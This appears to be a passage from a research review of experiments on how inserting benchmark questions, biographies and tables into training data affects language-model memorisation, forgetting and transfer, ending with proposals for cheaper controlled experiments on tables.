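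Nobody appears to have published this experiment for a language model and a table. But researchers have inserted test questions, book passages and biographies into training data, and their results provide some of the same comparisons.

### Copies and model size

In an early study, *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, from scratch on three versions of the same data. One version had no test data added, another included the test texts, and a third also included the prompts and correct answers. On SQuAD, a set of reading questions, the score for overlap with the correct answer rose from 9.1 without added test data to 9.8 with the texts and 11.5 with the texts, prompts and answers.

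Their other results are harder to interpret. Accuracy at judging film reviews rose from 48% to 55% with the texts alone, but always answering "positive" would have scored 56%, so the model may just have started to give that answer more often. On three of the four datasets, scores rose with the number of copies of the test data up to about ten, then fell.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, found no such fall with up to 144 copies. They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, at random positions in the training data. They held out 10,000 questions for comparison. The table gives accuracy in per cent for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, an amount known as Chinchilla-optimal.

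| Parameters | Not inserted | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42 | 48 | 57 | 81 | 96 |
| 350 million | 45 | 56 | 70 | 89 | 96 |
| 774 million | 49 | 65 | 81 | 93 | 96 |
| 1.6 billion | 52 | 68 | 82 | 92 | 95 |

When Bordt and colleagues put four copies of each benchmark question in the training data, accuracy rose by 6 percentage points for the smallest model and about 16 for the two largest. Nearly all of the gain came from memorising particular questions. In a separate check, a model that got over 97% of its inserted questions right scored 42.2% on unseen ones, compared with 41.9% for a model with no inserted questions. Learning the benchmarks' structure might have raised scores on unseen questions more if the researchers had not first removed near-duplicate questions.

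Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with competition mathematics problems in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*. They trained separate models on different numbers of copies of the problems, from none to 3,162. Scores jumped to near the maximum at about 100 copies, but fell to almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. This is good evidence of verbatim memorisation, but weak evidence that exposure never teaches anything more general, because the models had at most 344 million parameters and could hardly solve such problems.

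Larger models can remember a task even when it is reworded. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used invented programming tasks with four options, where the right option depended on an arbitrary fact linked to a key in the task. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model on opposite halves of the tasks, so each task could be compared with and without exposure. Without exposure, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B got about 25% right, the same as guessing. Exposure raised this by 3 to 11 points, and by almost as much when the tasks were reworded.

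Since nobody could work out the answers, the whole gain must come from memory, including the gain on the reworded tasks.

### Forgetting

Models can also forget test data as they train on more text. When Bordt and colleagues trained their smallest model on twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, 12 copies of a question raised accuracy by 18 points. At 15 times the optimal amount, 12 copies had no measurable effect.

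To track the effect of seen questions over time, the researchers inserted them only early in training. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on unseen ones. This further training had to use new text. When the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it kept some of its advantage on seen questions.

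They then tried a larger model, OLMo-7B, starting from a version saved partway through its original training. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared.

One cause is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update made at step $t_1$ that remains at step $t_2$ is

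$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2} (1-\gamma_i \lambda)$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate (the size of the step) and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. By this estimate, almost nothing remains of the updates from the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training, or from the first 10% of Llama 3 405B's. In their experiments, models forgot even faster than the formula implies. But early updates also influence later ones, so a share near zero doesn't prove that the model kept nothing from early in training.

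*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) supports these findings on a larger scale. The researchers trained matched models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, with and without inserted texts, and chose at random how often each text appeared, from 0 to 256 times. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised the texts less well than models trained on 100 billion. By the end of training, models showed no measurable memory of texts that had appeared only in the first quarter, but they had memorised texts from the last quarter better than texts spread throughout.

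Popular tables may be harder to forget. Copies of Adult and Titanic are so common that they probably appear throughout a model's training, and Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions spread evenly over training. They also warn that models may forget random strings at a different rate from benchmark questions, and the weight column in Adult is closer to random strings.

### Biographies that resemble rows

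Some of the biographies inserted in Hubble resemble table rows, though none of the inserted texts were tables. Each of these biographies gives nine facts about an invented person, using fixed sentences filled with values from a database. Some facts are partly predictable, since the person's name fits their nationality, but others, such as a long random ID, are not.

The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens chose a missing fact with almost perfect accuracy if the biography had appeared 16 times and the prompt included the other facts. It did much worse when given only the name. GPT-3.5 likewise supplied single values of the Diabetes dataset far more reliably than whole rows. The models also remembered some types of fact better than others, so a model may memorise one cell of a row and not another.

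Wei and colleagues also trained models on reworded versions of the biographies, and these models could still supply the facts. When there were many copies, the larger of these models was better at supplying the facts from the name alone than the model trained on exact copies. A model can therefore store a table's values without storing the file's text, for instance if it has seen the same rows in several formats.

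Since the researchers know what each Hubble model was trained on, they can measure how well other tests work. They tried four membership inference methods on MMLU questions, using the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The best AUC was 0.58 for questions inserted once, 0.94 for 16 copies and 1.0 for 64, so a single copy of a record is very hard to detect even under good conditions.

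### Learned structure and transfer

Training on some of a benchmark's questions does not always help a model answer the others. In Hubble, adding test questions to the training data gave little or no improvement on unseen questions from the same benchmarks, and sometimes made performance worse.

Fine-tuning can have a much larger effect. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, came closest to the four-model design, though with text benchmarks. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, on half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also fine-tuned it on the most similar texts in its own training data that were not duplicates. The benchmarks cover reasoning about stories (MuSR), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and short programming tasks (MBPP). Accuracy is in per cent:

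| Fine-tuned on | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested items | 87.9 | 48.4 | 63.0 |
| Other items from the benchmark | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Similar texts | 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| Nothing | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |

The same kind of exposure can affect different tasks quite differently. By the contrasts above, memorisation contributed less than 1 point on MuSR and 14 on MBPP, while structure learned from the benchmark contributed 19 points on MuSR and none on MBPP.

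The contrasts for structure and transfer are less reliable than the one for memorisation. The inserted items came with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, so the model may have learned Claude's approach to such problems as well as the structure of the benchmark. The similar texts came from data that Olmo 3 had probably trained on already, so the lack of a clear gain is weak evidence about transfer from a new dataset. ZebraLogic has a further problem, because Olmo 3's earlier training data already contained about half of it.

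Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether training on one benchmark helped with a related one, which is a more direct measure of transfer. Training on reworded MBPP tasks raised accuracy on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%. Each score has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. They found no gain for the other two benchmarks, but the related tests were poor choices because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on one and the other asked science questions instead of logic puzzles.

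Another way to get the resampled condition is to set aside part of a dataset, as Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) did in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 Large further on either the test items or an equal number of other items from the same dataset, then fine-tuned it on a third part. When summarising chat conversations, the model scored 27.0 after training on the test items, 26.4 after training on the other items and 25.8 after training on neither. These differences are only slightly larger than the variation between runs. On question answering, training on the test items often helped more than training on other items.

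Removing data can also separate the effect of duplicates from that of similar material. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment on Pearl, a model trained to rate image captions. Removing duplicates of test samples from its training data lowered its score from 61.3 to 57.6. A control version was trained without an equal amount of similar data but with the duplicates, and it kept the whole advantage on the duplicated samples, so the advantage came from the duplicates and not from the amount of similar data. A researcher could apply the same method to a table by removing Adult from one model's training data and an equal amount of other census data from another's.

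No published experiment appears to have inserted a related table into a language model's training data to measure transfer. Comparing Tabula-8B with a control tuned on general instructions does not replace such an experiment, because the models differed in much more than whether they had trained on tables.

### A controlled test on a model built for tables

In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Francesco Capano and Jonas Böhler ran a controlled experiment with tables. They used ConTextTab, which takes solved examples and a new row as input and predicts the missing label, rather than a general language model.

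Researchers can prompt a language model to reproduce a row because it can write any text, but ConTextTab can only choose among the labels in its examples. It is also trained to infer labels from those examples, which may make it less likely to memorise rows. ConTextTab trained on real tables, unlike the TabPFN models, which trained mainly on artificial ones.

Capano and Böhler fine-tuned ConTextTab on part of each of ten datasets that it had not seen, including ratings of beers and chocolate bars. Their method, ICLMEM, tests the model with prompts that don't indicate the right label. If a chocolate bar has two possible labels, the basic prompt contains its row twice, once with each label. A preference for the right label must therefore come from the model's parameters.

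They averaged the model's loss over 48 variations of this prompt (the loss is low when the model gives the right label a high probability). They then subtracted the loss of the original model, to allow for the difficulty of each row:

$$\Delta S(q) = S_{\text{fine-tuned}}(q) - S_{\text{original}}(q)$$

Here $q$ is the row being tested. If the model has memorised its fine-tuning rows, $\Delta S$ should be lower for them than for unseen rows of the same table.

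The best result on the beer data was identifying 49% of the fine-tuning rows while wrongly flagging 10% of the unseen ones. Such results depended on artificial conditions, with the same examples repeated for many rounds. When the model predicted 50 rows at each training step, 12% of runs showed signs of memorisation, compared with 1.8% at 512 rows per step. Training on several tables at once with randomly chosen examples reduced the number of datasets with signs of memorisation from five to one.

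Even the positive results may be partly chance. Capano and Böhler count any AUC above 0.5 as detectable, but a model with no memory of the rows would exceed 0.5 about half the time. They also tried 1,128 configurations, and in about 19% of runs the loss was higher for the fine-tuning rows than for the unseen ones, the opposite of what memorisation predicts. One result they list as detectable, for a baby products dataset, has an AUC of 0.66, but at a threshold that flags 10% of unseen rows, the test identified only 2% of the fine-tuning rows. Repeating the best configurations with new random splits would show which results can be reproduced.

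The same prompts could work with a language model. The comparison with unseen rows would be just as necessary, because general knowledge might lead the model to favour the right label for a row that was not in its training data.

### Scaling up the experiments

Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less compute than training one from scratch, but the model may have seen the data before. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes five pairs of training runs with and without inserted SQuAD questions, and for this reason limits its claims to the added effect of the new exposure. If a model had already memorised the Titanic dataset, inserting the file again might change little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that exposure doesn't matter.

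Fine-tuning also puts the inserted data at the end of training, where Hubble's results suggest that memorisation is strongest, so it may exaggerate the effect of data seen earlier in training. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling*, the paper that introduced Tabula-8B, suggests instead that fine-tuning might be less prone to memorisation than the original training, but does not test this.

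We can't easily extend the results to the largest models. Larger models need fewer copies of a text to memorise it, but they also train on more text, which dilutes each copy. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models, and the balance between the two effects could differ at that scale. Larger models also get more answers right zero-shot, so the same exposure may raise their scores by less.

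Cost is the main obstacle. The Hubble project used about 200,000 A100 GPU hours, and its largest models had only 8 billion parameters. Training four models for each table, with repeats to allow for chance, would be far too expensive for most researchers.

A version that needs less compute would insert many tables into one training run and assign each at random to one of the four conditions. Wei and colleagues found that their different kinds of inserted text barely affected each other, so one model could support many such experiments. Training a second model with the assignments exchanged, as Singh did, would let each table serve as its own control. Transfer would be the hardest to measure this way, because a table inserted for one comparison could be closely related to a table in another.
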